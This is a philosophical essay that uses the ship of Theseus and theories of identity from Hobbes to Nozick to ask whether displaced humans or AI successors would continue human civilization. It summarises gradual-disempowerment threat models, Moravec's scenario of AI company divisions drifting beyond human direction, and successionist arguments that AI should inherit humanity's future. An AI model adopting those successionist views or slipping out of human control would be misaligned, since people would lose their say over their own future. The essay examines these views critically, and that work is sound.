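# Surviving humans or AI successors: which would continue human civilization?

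## What is the puzzle, and what future is it applied to?

The ship of Theseus is an old philosophical puzzle about whether a thing remains the same thing after people have replaced all its parts. In 1655 the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Elements of Philosophy*, made the puzzle harder by adding a second ship. His version can be applied to a future in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems run the economy, the state and the production of culture, while biological humans live on at the margins. Both would have grown out of today's human civilization, meaning, loosely, the institutions, knowledge and ways of life that people have built up and handed down. Which of them, if either, would *be* that civilization?

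Whether the change would be good is a separate question. Someone could believe that the AI systems had become human civilization and still think the change was a catastrophe.

### The two ships

The first ship comes from the Greek biographer Plutarch. Theseus, the legendary king of Athens, sailed home from Crete with the young Athenians he had rescued by killing the Minotaur, and the city kept his thirty-oared ship as a monument. When a plank rotted, the Athenians replaced it with sound timber, and they kept doing so until the time of Demetrius of Phalerum, who governed Athens in the late fourth century BC. Philosophers there used the ship as a stock example in arguments about things that grow and change, and they disagreed about whether it was still the same ship.

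In Plutarch's story there is only one ship in the harbour, so it is easy to say that a ship can survive any number of repairs. Hobbes made the case harder by supposing that a man had kept the old planks as they were removed and later put them back together in the same order. His ship contains every piece of wood that went to Crete, each in its old place. If the Athenians had taken the vessel apart for the winter and put it back together in spring, few would have called the result a different ship. So the ship made from the old planks also has an excellent claim to be the original, and if both claims hold there are, in Hobbes's words, "two ships numerically the same, which is absurd".

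The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) separates two meanings of "identical". Two copies of this morning's newspaper are qualitatively identical, or exactly alike, but they are still two things. Numerical identity is being one and the same thing. A woman of seventy is numerically identical with the girl she was at seven, though the two are not much alike. The Athenians were arguing about numerical identity, since everybody could see that the repaired ship looked the same.

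Numerical identity is also transitive: if *a* is *b*, and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. The reason is simple. If *a* and *b* are one thing, whatever is true of *b* is true of *a*, a principle known as Leibniz's Law. Being *c* is true of *b*, so it is true of *a* as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the repaired ship Replacement and the rebuilt one Reassembly, and with those names the trouble takes three lines:

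1. Replacement is the original ship.
2. The original ship is Reassembly.
3. Therefore Replacement is Reassembly.

But Replacement and Reassembly are different ships, since they float in different places and one could burn without the other. Anyone who accepts the logic has to give up at least one of the two premises, or the assumption that there was only one original ship. Further research on the timber will not settle the question, because nobody disputes where each plank went.

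Hobbes raised the ship puzzle while asking whether an old man is the same man he was in his youth, and whether a city in different ages is the same city. He argued that if sameness of matter decides such cases, the man who is punished is never the man who sinned, because human bodies constantly change their matter, and the city that repeals a law is not the city that made it. If sameness of form decides them, two ships that exist at the same time would be one and the same ship.

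### The future in question

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could be marginalized without any AI system seizing power. They argue that societies serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because economies, cultures and states have never been able to run without human beings. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and even a dictatorship needs people to staff its secret police.

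If AI systems did all of this work better and more cheaply, people would no longer be needed for it. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose ground to firms that did not, and states would face the same pressure from rival states. Losses in one domain would also spread to others. For example, a government could make up for lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying its citizens an income, but it would then no longer depend on those citizens for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which can listen less to their people.

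They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, humans may live well, perhaps better than now, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, humans lose even the means to look after themselves.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live on capital, redistribution or a basic income, while labour's share of output falls toward zero | AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable |
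| Culture | Human art thrives in niches, while AI systems produce most of what people read, watch and hear | Culture operates mainly by and for AI systems, and people can neither follow it nor benefit from it |
| State | Elections continue, but AI systems draft and carry out much of the law, and votes steer little | The state serves its own survival, under rules that people cannot understand |

This is a hypothesis. The International Conference on Machine Learning listed the paper in 2025 as a *Position* paper, its label for papers that argue for a view. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against confusing such possibilities with established forecasts. They consider disempowerment permanent only if humanity has lost its influence over civilization's long-term course and every realistic way of regaining it, though people may still be alive and prosperous.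 Handing work to AI systems does not qualify as long as people can take the work back.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the account more sharply, calling it technologically deterministic because it traces the feedback that speeds up displacement but gives little room to the organised resistance and conflict that could slow or reverse it. This is a good reason to doubt that the world will move smoothly into this condition, but the question of identity remains because it requires only a possible future. The puzzle of Theseus's ship likewise works even though no one in Athens is known to have kept the old planks.

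Some people would choose a version of this future. In *Handing over humanity*, the essayist Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports that some people who build AI in San Francisco regard "handover" as one of the better outcomes. Humanity would cede control of its future to a benevolent AI and live on in comfort, in a civilization it no longer directs. Teslo thinks this is closer to a dystopia. People dispute how much support the idea has. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours handover, and calls the idea extremely unpopular with the general public. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has rejected the suggestion that he or the company supports it, but Williams is not persuaded. For the puzzle, it makes little difference whether people drift into this arrangement or choose it, because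 in both cases AI systems end up doing the work of civilization while humans are still alive.

### Fitting the ships to the future

The original ship is current human civilization. The new planks are AI systems that take over work such as accounting, policing, teaching or songwriting, one job at a time while the ship is at sea. The old planks are the people they replace. The AI systems that carry on society's main functions, taken together as one society, are the AI successors, and they correspond to Replacement. The displaced humans are the biological humans who survive without running those functions. Reassembly would be whatever they make of themselves afterwards.

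Ramsahoye's earlier essay, *The Ship of Theseus of the State*, uses the ship for this purpose but stops before that last step. Ramsahoye combines Plutarch's ship with Plato's image of the state as a vessel in need of a wise pilot, and imagines AI agents gradually replacing the captain and crew. The essay asks whether the result is the same ship, but soon turns to control and whether the new pilots would steer in the interest of humans. It gives the replaced crew no ship of their own, so there is only one candidate for the original ship, as in Plutarch's puzzle. That puzzle would be the right one if humanity died out, but if humans survive, there may be a second ship.

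The comparison is imperfect. The Athenians replaced old planks with new ones of the same shape that did the same job, so the repaired ship was indistinguishable from the original. AI successors might be nothing like the society they grew out of. A closer parallel would be a ship whose owners gradually turned it into a lighthouse as they replaced its planks. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy devoted almost entirely to vast computing infrastructure and to calculations that no human understands, serving goals that matter to no human.

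Displaced humans also differ somewhat from old planks, because oak can last for centuries and people don't. Reassembly contains the very wood that Theseus sailed on, but a century after the change, hardly any of the displaced humans would have belonged to the earlier civilization. They would be the children and great-grandchildren of its members. Civilization has always replaced its people this way, generation by generation, and few people think it ended each time. So the humans' claim has to rest on descent, on being the same kind of creature, or on what their parents taught them, rather than on being the original material.

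The most consequential mismatch concerns the rebuilding. Hobbes's collector put the planks back together "in the same order", and without that there would be no second ship and no puzzle. Hobbes allowed that a body stays the same body whether its parts lie together or scattered, so a heap of old planks may well be the same wood as the original, but it isn't a ship, because nobody can sail it. Displaced humans might likewise remain a heap, with billions of people who are healthy and even happy but maintain no order of their own. In a civilization, the planks' order corresponds to the arrangements by which people act together, such as a council that can levy a tax, a court whose rulings its neighbours obey, or a school that trains its next teachers.

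Two versions of the future follow, and the answer may differ between them.

In the dependents case, displaced humans have food, housing and care, but they live scattered through a society that AI systems run, and they govern nothing. Kulveit and colleagues describe a harsh version, likening people to "cattle in an industrial farm", fed and housed by systems that they neither understand nor influence. The well-kept inhabitants in Teslo's account of handover come close to this case too, though they live more comfortably. These humans correspond to the heap of planks. One might even doubt that they have left the first ship, since they live aboard it as passengers.

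In the enclave case, displaced humans keep self-governing communities with working institutions. The AI successors still command most of the world's wealth and power, and the enclaves may buy their electricity and medicine from them. The key difference is that the people inside decide how to live together and have the means to carry out their decisions. In the puzzle, this corresponds to rebuilding a ship from the old planks, perhaps a smaller one, but one that floats. Kulveit and colleagues point to the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever, with more elaborate art and stronger ties between tribes, yet remain at the margins of modern states. Their comparison concerns only culture, while the enclave case also includes government.

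This division does not match the one between relative and absolute disempowerment. A rich population living on stipends could be dependents, while a poor valley with its own parliament could be an enclave. Humans who could no longer feed themselves, and whom nobody fed, would fit neither case and would soon die out, leaving the AI successors as the only claimant. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds and along different paths in different political systems. If so, enclaves might survive in some regions while people elsewhere became dependents. Organised resistance that fell short of victory might still secure an enclave.

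To the question of which continues human civilization there are four possible answers:

- The humans. Civilization stays with its people, and the AI systems are something new that took over its machinery.
- The AI successors. Civilization went on through a long change of parts, and the displaced humans are what came out of it along the way.
- Both. As a claim about numerical identity this runs into the three-line argument, so its defenders must say that there were two civilizations all along, or that continuing a thing is less than being that thing.
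- Neither. Human civilization came to an end and left survivors on one side and heirs on the other.

One could consistently say that the humans would continue human civilization if they had a self-governing enclave, but that the AI successors would if the humans were scattered dependents. The American philosopher Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, which weighs each claimant against its rivals, allows for this. Hobbes would first have wanted to settle what the name "human civilization" stands for.

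## What does the name "human civilization" stand for?

Hobbes answered his own puzzle by asking what the name means. To ask whether a thing is still the same, we have to call it something, such as "body", "man", "ship" or "city", and Hobbes held that what has to stay the same depends on the name we use. On this view, Socrates in old age is the same man as the infant Socrates but not the same body, because he has grown and a body must keep its size to remain the same body. Hobbes sorted names into three kinds.

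| What people gave the name for | Hobbes's examples | The thing stays the same as long as |
|---|---|---|
| Matter alone | Water, a body | The matter is the same, whether together or scattered |
| A form that is a "beginning of motion" | A man, a river, a city | Its motions or acts keep coming from the same source |
| An accident, meaning a feature such as shape | A ship | The matter that has the shape is the same |

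Hobbes defines a ship as "matter so figured", meaning wood in a certain shape, so the ship is wherever its planks are. On this view, the ship the collector rebuilt from the old planks is Theseus's ship. The repaired ship in the harbour, which has none of the old wood left, is a numerically different ship, though halfway through the repairs it was "partly the same, and partly not the same". Lundgren (2025), in *Hobbes' Ship of Theseus*, also concludes that the rebuilt ship is the original, but argues from intuitions about everyday objects. He holds that the repaired ship could have been the original if somebody had destroyed the old parts.

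Hobbes treated cities the opposite way. He held that a city is the same if its acts "proceed continually from the same institution, whether the men be the same or no". Suppose the Athenians had emigrated to an island, one family at a time over a century, and newcomers had taken their seats in the assembly and the courts. The islanders would be Athens by the rule for ships, but the newcomers would be Athens by the rule for cities, because the decrees still come from the Athenian assembly.

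So the displaced humans have the better claim if a civilization is like a ship, and the AI successors do if it is like a city. Hobbes's rule doesn't settle which it is like, and he had trouble deciding even what "ship" stands for. Adriaenssen and Alma (2021), in *Thomas Hobbes and Thomas White on Identity and Discontinuous Existence*, compare the familiar version with an earlier, unpublished treatise that Hobbes wrote against his friend Thomas White. In that treatise, "ship" stands for a form. A ship is something that can sail, so if the crew removes an essential part, such as the rudder, the ship ceases to exist, and fitting a new rudder produces a new ship. Yet Hobbes also wrote there that a ship taken apart and rebuilt with the same planks and nails is the same ship, although it too had stopped being able to sail. Adriaenssen and Alma find the two passages incompatible. They think Hobbes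 may have become dissatisfied with this account, since he later held that a ship's identity depends on its matter.

On the earlier view, set out in the treatise, a city lasts as long as its government has "continuous order and motion". Adriaenssen and Alma infer that a thing named for its form cannot come back once it has stopped existing. Displaced humans who lost all self-government and refounded their city two generations later would therefore have a new city of the old kind. If "civilization" is a name of this sort, the enclaves can claim it only if their institutions never lapsed. The same rule allows gradual replacement. Adriaenssen and Alma point out that a crew could renew a rudder piece by piece without the ship ever losing it. AI systems that took over a state one office at a time, without interrupting its government, would also satisfy the rule.

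### When is a city the same?

In *Politics*, Aristotle asked what makes a state the same state over time, because of a dispute about unpaid debts. When a democracy replaced a tyranny, some people refused to honour the old contracts on the ground that the tyrant, not the state, had made them. Aristotle thought a state was a partnership of citizens in a constitution, so its sameness "consists chiefly in the sameness of the constitution", even if the inhabitants are entirely different. He rejected location as the test, since one could build a wall around the whole Peloponnese without making it a single city. Nor did he think having the same inhabitants was enough, because a tragic chorus and a comic chorus may have the same members and still be different choruses. He added that whether the new government ought to pay the debts was a separate question.

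Aristotle therefore agrees with Hobbes that a city can survive a complete change of people, but he is much stricter about changes of government. By a constitution he means the arrangement of offices, especially the highest, which determines who rules, such as the people in a democracy or the few in an oligarchy. If AI systems came to hold the highest offices, the constitution would have changed and, on his view, they would be running a new state, even if every court had kept sitting.

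The dependents would not be the old state either. Aristotle defines a citizen as someone who shares in judging and in holding office. Living in the state is not enough, since slaves and resident foreigners do that too, and he calls a person excluded from its honours "no better than an alien". He adds that rulers who conceal such an exclusion do so to deceive their fellow inhabitants, a remark that fits a future in which elections continue but decide little.

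In *Of personal identity*, a chapter on what makes someone the same person over time, the Scottish philosopher David Hume compared the soul to a republic, which may replace its members as well as "its laws and constitutions" and still be the same individual republic. Cause and effect hold it together, because its members give rise to others who carry it on. AI systems that human officials commissioned, trained and put to work would continue that chain of cause and effect.

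But Hume also thought that identity of this kind is a fiction. Strictly speaking, any change of parts makes a different thing, but people overlook the difference when their thoughts pass smoothly from one stage to the next. They are more likely to overlook it if the change is slow, if it is small in proportion to the whole, or if the parts still work toward a "common end", as the parts of a much-repaired ship do. A slow handover would therefore feel like continuity to the people who lived through it. On Hume's account, that feeling needs explaining and is not evidence of a deeper fact of identity.

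His best example here is a parish church. The old brick building falls into ruin, and the parish puts up a new one in stone, in a modern style. The two buildings share only their relation to the parishioners, yet people call them the same church. Hume noted that people do this easily because the first building is gone before the second exists, so nobody ever sees both. People who saw AI successors and displaced humans side by side would find it harder. The example also helps the humans' case, though Hume did not have this in mind, because when everything else about an institution has changed, the people it is for may be the only thing left that could make it the same one.

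No founder defined "human civilization", and until now nobody had to choose what it meant, because the people who descended from earlier humans also staffed the courts, spoke the languages and made the decisions. KunYuan, who founded an AI research lab in Singapore, complained in a 2026 essay that people who worry about AI slide between meanings of "humanity": the biological species, the sum of people's preferences, the members of an institutional order, and the open set of future possibilities. Two people who both want to protect humanity can therefore have different things in mind. The term "human civilization" is at least as loose. It could mean a line of human descent, a culture, a set of institutions, or a people deciding its own course.

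### A line of human descent

The best argument for descent is that little else has lasted. A Sumerian scribe would find almost nothing of his gods, laws, language or trade today. Yet people speak of one human civilization that goes back to places like Sumer, and one thing that has certainly continued without a break since then is parents raising children. If the name stands for that line of descent, the displaced humans continue human civilization in the enclave case, and just as fully in the dependents case, because scattered and powerless people still have families.

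Some people who work on AI expect the biological line to end by choice. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, recounts a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host congratulated his guests on being the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, since people could now upload their minds instead. The political theorist Charles T. Rubin argued against such hopes in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, answering Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had written that "we will be software". Rubin objects to the "we" because such forecasts describe "not continuity but radical disjunction". A machine that thinks far faster than a person, forgets nothing and has different senses would have different abilities and interests from the embodied person it started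 as. Rubin thinks humans probably share more with their distant lemur-like ancestors than their machine progeny would share with them. Even love and curiosity are human traits, and the successors may not have them.

This argument rests on shared nature, and ancestry matters to it only because human nature has so far passed from parent to child. It also leaves open how much that nature may change. Pope Leo had written of a duty "to remain profoundly human". In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel replies that "human" has never been a fixed category, since farming changed the shape of people's jaws and algorithms are now changing their attention. A defender of descent can accept all this, because children are still their parents' children however much they differ from them.

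Descent may be necessary for continuing human civilization, but it can hardly be sufficient, because the human line existed for hundreds of thousands of years before cities, writing or states. The line could also outlast civilization, if a catastrophe left a few bands of foragers with no memory of what came before. Aristotle raised a related objection to defining a citizen as the child of citizens. The definition cannot apply to the founders of a city, who had no citizen parents, and he thought it better to say that they were citizens because they shared in the government.

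### A culture that machines could inherit

Those who favour the AI successors often accept the test of descent and claim that machines pass it. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist and former AI researcher Robin Hanson calls AIs "literally our descendants". He counts as a person's "genes" whatever codes for the behaviour of that person and their descendants. By this definition, most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. Hanson argues that developers are now giving AI systems a tendency to value things like laughter, friendship, music, law and democracy, and that these systems will tend to pass the same values on when they help to build better ones. He concludes that AIs carry our genes, and that anyone who fights them because they are strange makes a "huge evolutionary mistake".

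The answer depends on how "descendant" is defined. If inheriting a culture is enough, then a pupil descends from her teacher, and every country with Roman law descends from Rome. People do talk that way, but they are then tracing culture, regardless of family line.

There is also a good argument that the name stands for culture. If everyone woke up tomorrow having forgotten everything they had ever learned, every body, building and family tie would still be there, but civilization would be gone. Moravec based his forecast in *Mind Children* (1988) on civilization's dependence on what people learn. Genes once determined almost everything about our ancestors, he argued, but people now rely on a growing store of information outside their genes, in brains, libraries and computers. He granted that this culture "still depends utterly on biological human beings", but predicted that once machines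 could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, it would pass "directly from generation to generation" of machinery. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, he said that the robots "will be a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults.

Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, gives examples from engineering of designs that outlived their materials. Radios kept the same basic circuit when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and bridges kept the arch when iron replaced stone. In this analogy, culture is the design and human beings were its first material.

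The comparison with children is imperfect, though, because children usually take over when their parents have died or retired, and are then the only heirs. Displaced humans would still be alive, raising children who spoke human languages and sang human songs. Both groups would have learned from the same ancestors, so learning human culture could not by itself give the AI successors a stronger claim to continue human civilization.

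Moravec's idea has followers today, whom Samuel calls AI successionists. They regard AI as humanity's rightful heir even if humans go extinct. Many of them gather around Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organises "Worthy Successor" symposia and interviews. Samuel attended one symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, where the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella's aim, according to an excerpt republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, is an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future of life.

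Most of what these people say is about value rather than continuity. Faggella describes consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that carries it for now, perhaps not the best one available. Such a flame could pass to a being that knows no human language and has never heard of Rome. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, the movement to develop AI as fast as possible, writes that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which leaves open whether it has any to human culture. Others at the New York meeting hoped that people would merge with AI. One guest, a researcher at a major AI company, did claim continuity. He told Samuel that because developers had trained the AIs on human text, the human spirit would in some sense live on even if no humans did. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that such ideas catch on because people who build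 AI feel a painful conflict about the work, and this belief makes them the heroes. That may well be right, but the belief could still be true.

The researcher's claim fails for a simpler reason. A library whose last reader had died would meet his standard, but a culture continues only if someone uses it and adds to it. AI successors might do that superbly with mathematics, engineering and law. But much of human culture, such as cooking, courtship, nursing a baby and burying the dead, is about having a human body. AI systems could store every recipe ever written without anyone eating a meal. Those practices would stay with the displaced humans, even if those humans were dependents, so the culture would be divided between them and the AI successors.

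How it divided would also change over time. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson expects competition to make the cultures of digital minds "evolve quickly away from prior bio-human cultures". This is hard to reconcile with his earlier assurance that AIs would hand on friendship and democracy. He answers that we already leave each human generation free to change its culture, and that digital minds should have the same freedom. One reader of the essay replied that a Stone Age hunter-gatherer who saw today's world would be baffled by most of it but would still recognise families, love and beauty, whereas they would recognise nothing in a future of pristine, empty houses. Moravec's own claim depended on this kind of continuity. The Futurist (1999) quotes him as saying that the machines would count as children of our minds because they would "learn our skills, and share our goals and values".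 If the machines stopped sharing those goals and values, as in Kulveit and colleagues' picture of an economy devoted to calculations that matter to no human, the displaced humans would be the only ones still practising anything like the old culture.

### Institutions, and whom they serve

Third, the name could stand for the working order of society, meaning its courts, markets, ministries and schools and the jobs they do. This extends Hobbes's rule for cities to civilization as a whole, and it fits how people treat organisations that outlive their members. A two-hundred-year-old bank has none of its original staff, but its customers still think of it as the same bank. The AI successors would carry on nearly all of this order, while dependents would carry on none of it. An enclave would have institutions too, and if its council had sat without a break since before the change, the enclave could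 claim to continue at least that part of the old order.

However, AI successors would not continue human civilization merely by performing the same functions. An empire that conquers a kingdom may collect taxes, try thieves and mend roads better than the king did, but it has still ended the kingdom. The successors' acts must also proceed from what Hobbes calls "the same institution".

Hobbes's other examples give some support to the AI successors. He says a river is the same as long as it flows from the same fountain, whether "the same water, or other water, or something else than water" flows from it. By the same reasoning, perhaps a city need not consist of people. Hobbes requires only an unbroken series of acts from the same source. AI systems that gained their posts through contracts, appointments and acts of parliament would meet this requirement, while a machine that seized power by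 force would have a much weaker claim to continuity.

But people set up institutions for a purpose, usually their own benefit. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes used "institution" to mean the founding of a commonwealth, in which people agree with one another to obey a sovereign so that they can live in peace and be protected. If that agreement is the source of a commonwealth's acts, it is doubtful that acts which ignore the people who made it still come from it.

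Moravec's 1993 forecast is a useful test because it describes change in stages. At first, fully automated companies on Earth pay taxes that give everyone a pension, which he calls "the long, comfortable retirement" of the human race. Only humans vote. The law writes the companies' duties, including respect for human rights, into their software, so that they have no desire to cheat. The companies then open research divisions in space, which send new designs home and receive reports on what customers want. Eventually some parent companies fail, leaving their divisions on their own. The built-in laws seldom apply so far from customers and tax collectors, and the divisions go on altering themselves "without direction from human voters". Moravec thinks they will probably keep much of corporate law anyway, since a good reputation is worth having.

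The company on Earth is plainly still the institution that people founded. The stranded division has an equally unbroken history and many of the same legal habits, but it no longer deals with the people its founders built it to serve. Moravec calls it an ex-company, which seems right.

An institution does not necessarily end when it stops serving its members. If it did, no government could betray its people, because by turning against them it would become a different government that had promised them nothing. Suppose that software runs a pension fund flawlessly for years and then stops paying the pensioners. They would sue that fund, because it is still the one that owes them money. An institution can also survive a change of purpose, as when a college that trained priests in 1400 teaches engineering today.

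The cheating fund differs from the ex-company because its pensioners still have standing. They are on the books, and some court or trustee is supposed to hear them. Nobody on Earth has any such claim on the stranded division. This suggests a way to apply Hobbes's phrase. AI successors act from the same institution as long as displaced humans remain its members, with claims that some office has to answer, even if it answers them badly. If humans have become wards whom the system feeds for reasons of its own, or pests that it tolerates, then the old institution has lost its members and something else is using its offices.

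Hobbes might have accepted that a commonwealth continues when its people become well-kept dependents of AI. Its subjects bargained for safety and not for a share in government, so they would be getting roughly what the founders agreed to. Aristotle is harder to satisfy. He distinguished a master's rule over slaves, which looks after them only because the master needs them alive, from rule for the good of the governed, like a doctor's care for a patient. A benevolent AI government could be of the second kind, but he also held that citizens who are equals expect to take turns holding office, and dependents would never have a turn. Both philosophers agree that a city can outlive all its inhabitants, but they would probably disagree about whether it had survived its people becoming dependents.

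### A people that directs its own course

The last account, suggested by Aristotle's idea of a citizen, is that a civilization exists as long as its people direct their own course. A town that votes to move its harbour does this, while a herd that a farmer drives to another field does not. On this view a civilization consists of what people do together through their own judgments and decisions, so it ends when they stop making them, even if the people live on.

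KunYuan comes closest to this view. The essay calls it "subjecthood death" when humans are alive, production continues and institutions run smoothly, but humanity is no longer "the subject of its own future". AI systems gradually come to define the problem, screen the evidence, rank the options and supply the reasons, until a person only clicks to confirm, though the files still record a human decision at every step. KunYuan believes this process was already under way in 2026.

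Moravec describes something similar in *The Age of Robots*, but far more cheerfully. Humans keep the vote and set the taxes, and their main job as voters is to protect their pensions. The companies, competing for customers, build such detailed models of human psychology that they can steer people with small cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". These voters are citizens by Aristotle's definition, but it is doubtful that they direct anything.

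On KunYuan's view, then, dependents would not continue human civilization. Neither would the AI successors, because KunYuan counts only the embodied human species as the subject whose future is at stake, never an institution or an AI system alongside it. The answer would then be "neither", and the human future would have ended while humans were still alive. An enclave, however small, could continue human civilization if its people really made their own decisions. If we dropped KunYuan's restriction and treated the AI successors as a people, they would certainly be directing a course, but we would still have to rely on descent, culture or institutions to show that it was *our* course.

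On Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, Joe Carlsmith, who writes on AI and philosophy, described a future that would avoid the problem. He treats AI as a set of tools that might help people think more clearly, and he thinks a worthy successor would be a wiser civilization rather than a replacement for humanity. If people went on judging for themselves with better tools, there would be only one candidate for the name "human civilization," no matter how much of the work machines did.

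The main difficulty for this account is that most people who ever lived in a civilization directed very little of it. Serfs, slaves, the subjects of emperors and nearly all women had no say in government, yet nobody denies that ancient Egypt was a civilization. It is also unclear whether anyone directs the present one. Hanson thinks that today's dominant world culture is drifting into dysfunction and that most of the ways to correct it are long shots. One could reply that somebody in Egypt was making decisions, and that even serfs used their own judgement about fields, children and neighbours. But if that counts as enough self-direction, then dependents who choose their friends, their prayers and how to raise their children have kept some too, and they differ from an enclave only in degree.

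Most people who use the phrase "human civilization" probably mean some mixture of these things, since they have never had to separate them. Hobbes called a ship with some old planks and some new ones "partly the same". He could have said the same of a civilization whose families continued in one successor and whose courts continued in another. But he gave no way to decide whether the families or the courts should count for more.

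## What does the closest-continuer theory say?

Robert Nozick, who taught philosophy at Harvard, allowed for weighing such things against each other in the first chapter of *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). According to a Boston Review review of the same title, Nozick had given up on arguments meant to force a reader's agreement. He wanted to explain how something could be true despite a sceptic's challenge, in this case how a thing can stay the same while it changes.

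Nozick's theory, roughly, is that a later thing is the same thing as an earlier one if it continues the earlier one closely enough, and more closely than anything else does.

### What a continuer has to do

A continuer must grow causally out of the original; resembling it is not enough. In passages from the chapter reproduced in *closest continuer, closest predecessor and the quandary of overlap situations* (2010), Nozick imagines that as you die, molecules elsewhere in the universe happen to form an exact copy of your brain in a healthier body. The copy seems to remember your whole life, but nothing about you produced it, so it is not you or even a distant continuer of you. Conversely, after an injury or a terrible shock, someone may have a quite different character that still came from their earlier one.

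A distant planet that had invented parliaments and sonnets by coincidence would fail this test. The AI successors and the displaced humans would both pass, because people built the AI systems, trained them on human writing and gave them their positions, and the displaced humans learned their languages and habits from their parents.

Nozick requires a continuer to depend causally on the original, but it doesn't have to exist without a break. In his example, a repairer takes a watch completely apart and puts it back together, and the customer collects the same watch, though for a while there was no watch. By Hobbes's early rule, people who refounded their city after a lapse in self-government would have a new city. On Nozick's theory, the refounded city could be the same city as the old one, as long as it grew out of the old city and nothing else continued that city more closely.

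That last proviso sets the theory apart. Suppose technicians build an exact duplicate of you while you are still alive. You are still you, and the duplicate is somebody else, however well it "remembers" your childhood. Now suppose that you are dying, and a machine moves the patterns in your brain into a blank brain in another body, after which your old body dies. Nozick thinks the person who wakes up could be you, though no physical part of you is left. In both cases the new person has your psychology and a new body, but in the first case a closer continuer still exists. If two continuers are equally close, neither is the original. So whether the AI successors are human civilization could depend on whether any humans are left, which some critics find absurd.

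Nozick requires the closest continuer to also be close enough, and he thinks that how close it must be depends on the kind of thing in question. When a library burns down, the closest continuer of its books may be a heap of ash, which grew out of them but is too different to count as the books. If every human died and the AI economy had turned into the calculations Kulveit and colleagues describe, which matter to no human, the AI successors would be the closest continuer of human civilization because nothing else was left. They might still not be close enough to count as that civilization.

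Nozick also considers a stricter rule, which he reaches through three imaginary operations. In the first, a surgeon moves half of your brain, with your whole psychology, into another body, and the rest of you dies. Nozick thinks you survive in the new body. In the second, the surgeon discards a damaged half of your brain, and you survive with the half that remains. The third combines the first two, so that one half goes on working in your old body while the other half works in a new one. The person in the old body seems to be closer, since he has your psychology and most of your body, so he ought to be you.

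But Nozick is hesitant about this result. He suggests that it may really be a tie, or that a continuer may have to be closer by a clear margin and "decisively beat out the competition". Coburn (1985), in *Personal Identity Revisited*, complains that Nozick raises one of his conditions, apparently this one, as a mere possibility and then seems to adopt it some twenty pages later. If a clear margin is required, a candidate that is only narrowly the closest does not qualify, and "neither" becomes a more likely answer for civilization.

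### A schema without weights

Nozick calls the theory a schema, a framework with details still to fill in. It leaves open which dimensions determine how close two things are and how much each dimension counts. He expects both to vary with the kind of thing being compared.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick (1938—2002)* uses a story by the English philosopher John Locke to show that Nozick's theory leaves open whether psychology or the body counts for more. One morning, the man who wakes up in a cobbler's body has all the memories of a prince and none of the cobbler's. He is the prince's closest continuer if psychology counts for more, but if the body does, the closest continuer is whoever wakes up in the prince's body.

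Hobbes's rules for ships and cities then become extreme cases, in which all the weight goes to matter for a ship and to the source of its acts for a city. Nozick allows any weighting in between, so someone can hold that a civilization is partly a line of descent and partly a set of institutions.

*The Rationality of Self-Revolutions* (Barrette, 2008) traces the importance of being closest to Nozick's account of classification. On that account, a useful way of sorting things makes the members of each group as alike as possible and the groups as different from one another as possible. So two things belong together if they are close enough and nothing outside the group is closer to either of them than the other members are. Nozick sorts the stages of an object's history in the same way, which makes identity over time a compromise between two extremes. If he demanded exact similarity, every group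 would shrink to a single point at a single instant and nothing would last, but if he allowed any grouping, we would learn nothing from calling something a ship.

Barrette adds that the likenesses that matter depend on the purpose of the classification. A historian of technology and a historian of religion could therefore classify the same future differently without either being wrong.

### Looking back from the later thing

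Nozick also requires that the original be the closest predecessor of the later thing, not only that the later thing be the closest continuer of the original. For example, suppose a supermarket chain buys a village bakery, closes the shop and keeps the recipe for its rye bread. The chain is the bakery's closest continuer, but it is not the bakery, because it continues the chain as it was before the purchase far more closely.

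AI successors could fail this test even if they passed the others. If one company's systems came to run the world, they might continue that company, with its software and ways of working, more closely than they continued human civilization. In that case, the company would have outgrown the civilization around it. Enclaves face the same risk, since an enclave that grew out of a monastery might just be the monastery with more people in it. The comparison with the bakery is inexact, because a company or a monastery is already part of human civilization, while the bakery was never part of the chain. It is not obvious how to weigh a part against the whole it belongs to.

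Both tests still leave a further choice, because small changes add up. Stage B can be the closest continuer of stage A, and C of B, without C being the closest continuer of A. Nozick describes four ways to link the stages into one lasting thing. In the simplest, each stage only has to be the closest and close enough continuer of the stage just before it. At the other extreme, every later stage has to be a closer continuer of the original than anything else that exists at that time. In the two options in between, the chain runs until it ends, and then another line continues from an earlier stage.

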